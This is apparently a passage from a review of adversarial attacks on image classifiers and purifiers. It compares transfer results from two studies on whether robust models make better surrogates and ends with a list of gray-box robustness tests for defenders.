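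To look for a cause, the researchers mapped which pixel values an attack could still use. For classifiers, they marked each value as having a positive, negative or negligible gradient. For purifiers, they added small random changes to the image and marked where the output stayed sensitive to them. The maps of adversarially trained classifiers resembled one another, as did the maps of every pair of purifiers, but the maps of ordinary classifiers had little in common. The purifier comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because two unrelated maps would also score as similar if both marked most of the image the same way.

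Attacks transferred much less often between adversarially trained classifiers than between purifiers. With a budget of 4/255, PGD perturbations made on one robust classifier fooled the others on 5.8% of images on average, compared with 14% to 42% when PGD had the victim's weights.

### Are robust models better surrogates?

If robust models share weaknesses, an attacker may want to use one as a surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025) concludes that adversarial examples made on adversarially trained models transfer better, but the transparency study, published a month earlier, reports that a surrogate's robustness hardly matters. Their ImageNet results, all converted to error rates, compare as follows.

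| | *Defense That Attacks* | Transparency study |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | Four architectures, each with ordinary and adversarial training | Eight undefended and three defended models |
| Victims | 8 defended, 8 undefended | 17 defended, 68 undefended |
| Attack | One momentum attack | Average of nine attacks |
| Budget | 16/255 | 4/255 |
| Errors of defended victims, defended surrogates | 86.8% | 31.8–32.7% |
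| Errors of defended victims, undefended surrogates | 51.9% | 30.0% |
| Errors of undefended victims, defended surrogates | 73.4% | 29.6–32.4% |
| Errors of undefended victims, undefended surrogates | 67.1% | 57.4% |

Both papers find that defended surrogates work better against defended victims. The transparency study's "no correlation" result concerns only whether, among ten defended CIFAR-10 surrogates, the more robust ones transferred better to other defended models. The correlations for the nine attacks lay between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten surrogates, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.9, so the experiment could easily have missed a real relation.

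The papers conflict on undefended victims, against which defended surrogates worked slightly better than undefended ones in one paper and far worse in the other. The perturbation budget may explain much of this difference. In the shared-vulnerability study, PGD with a budget of 16/255 succeeded on 68% to 79% of images against three undefended architectures when the surrogate was a robust transformer, but on 3% to 9% against three architectures when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50. The researchers suspect that large perturbations from robust models damage the image content itself, which would reduce the accuracy of almost any classifier.

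The strength of the surrogates' training may matter too. *Defense That Attacks* trained its models against perturbations of only 2/255, which made them mildly robust. In the transparency study, one attack, LGV, first retrains the surrogate at a high learning rate, which may reduce its robustness. With the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, LGV caused a 95.5% error rate on undefended victims, while none of the other eight attacks exceeded 33%.

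### What a defender should test

A model that resists FGSM computed on itself may be robust, or it may have gradients that lead FGSM astray, and the test cannot tell the two apart. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network would have passed, although a ten-step attack fooled it on every image. A defender who wants to know about gray-box attacks should add several tests:

- Compute FGSM and momentum examples on undefended models of several architectures, including the victim's own. On MNIST, the most damaging surrogate had a different architecture.
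- Retrain the victim from a new random seed, with the same data and the same defence, and use the copy as a surrogate. *DVERGE* uses this test for an attacker who knows the defence.
- Use public models with similar defences as surrogates, as well as early snapshots of the victim. For a purifier, compute the attack through other purifiers, including strong ones.
- Repeat each test at several budgets. Accuracy that rises with the budget is a sign that the attack is failing to find the damaging perturbations.
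- Run an iterative white-box attack with random starting points as a check. If transferred examples do more damage than this attack, the white-box result is too optimistic.
- Report the worst result along with the average, which can hide a near-total failure against one attack.

The defender also has to repeat the tests as attacks improve, because the 2017 results for ensemble adversarial training did not hold against the attack from 2020.
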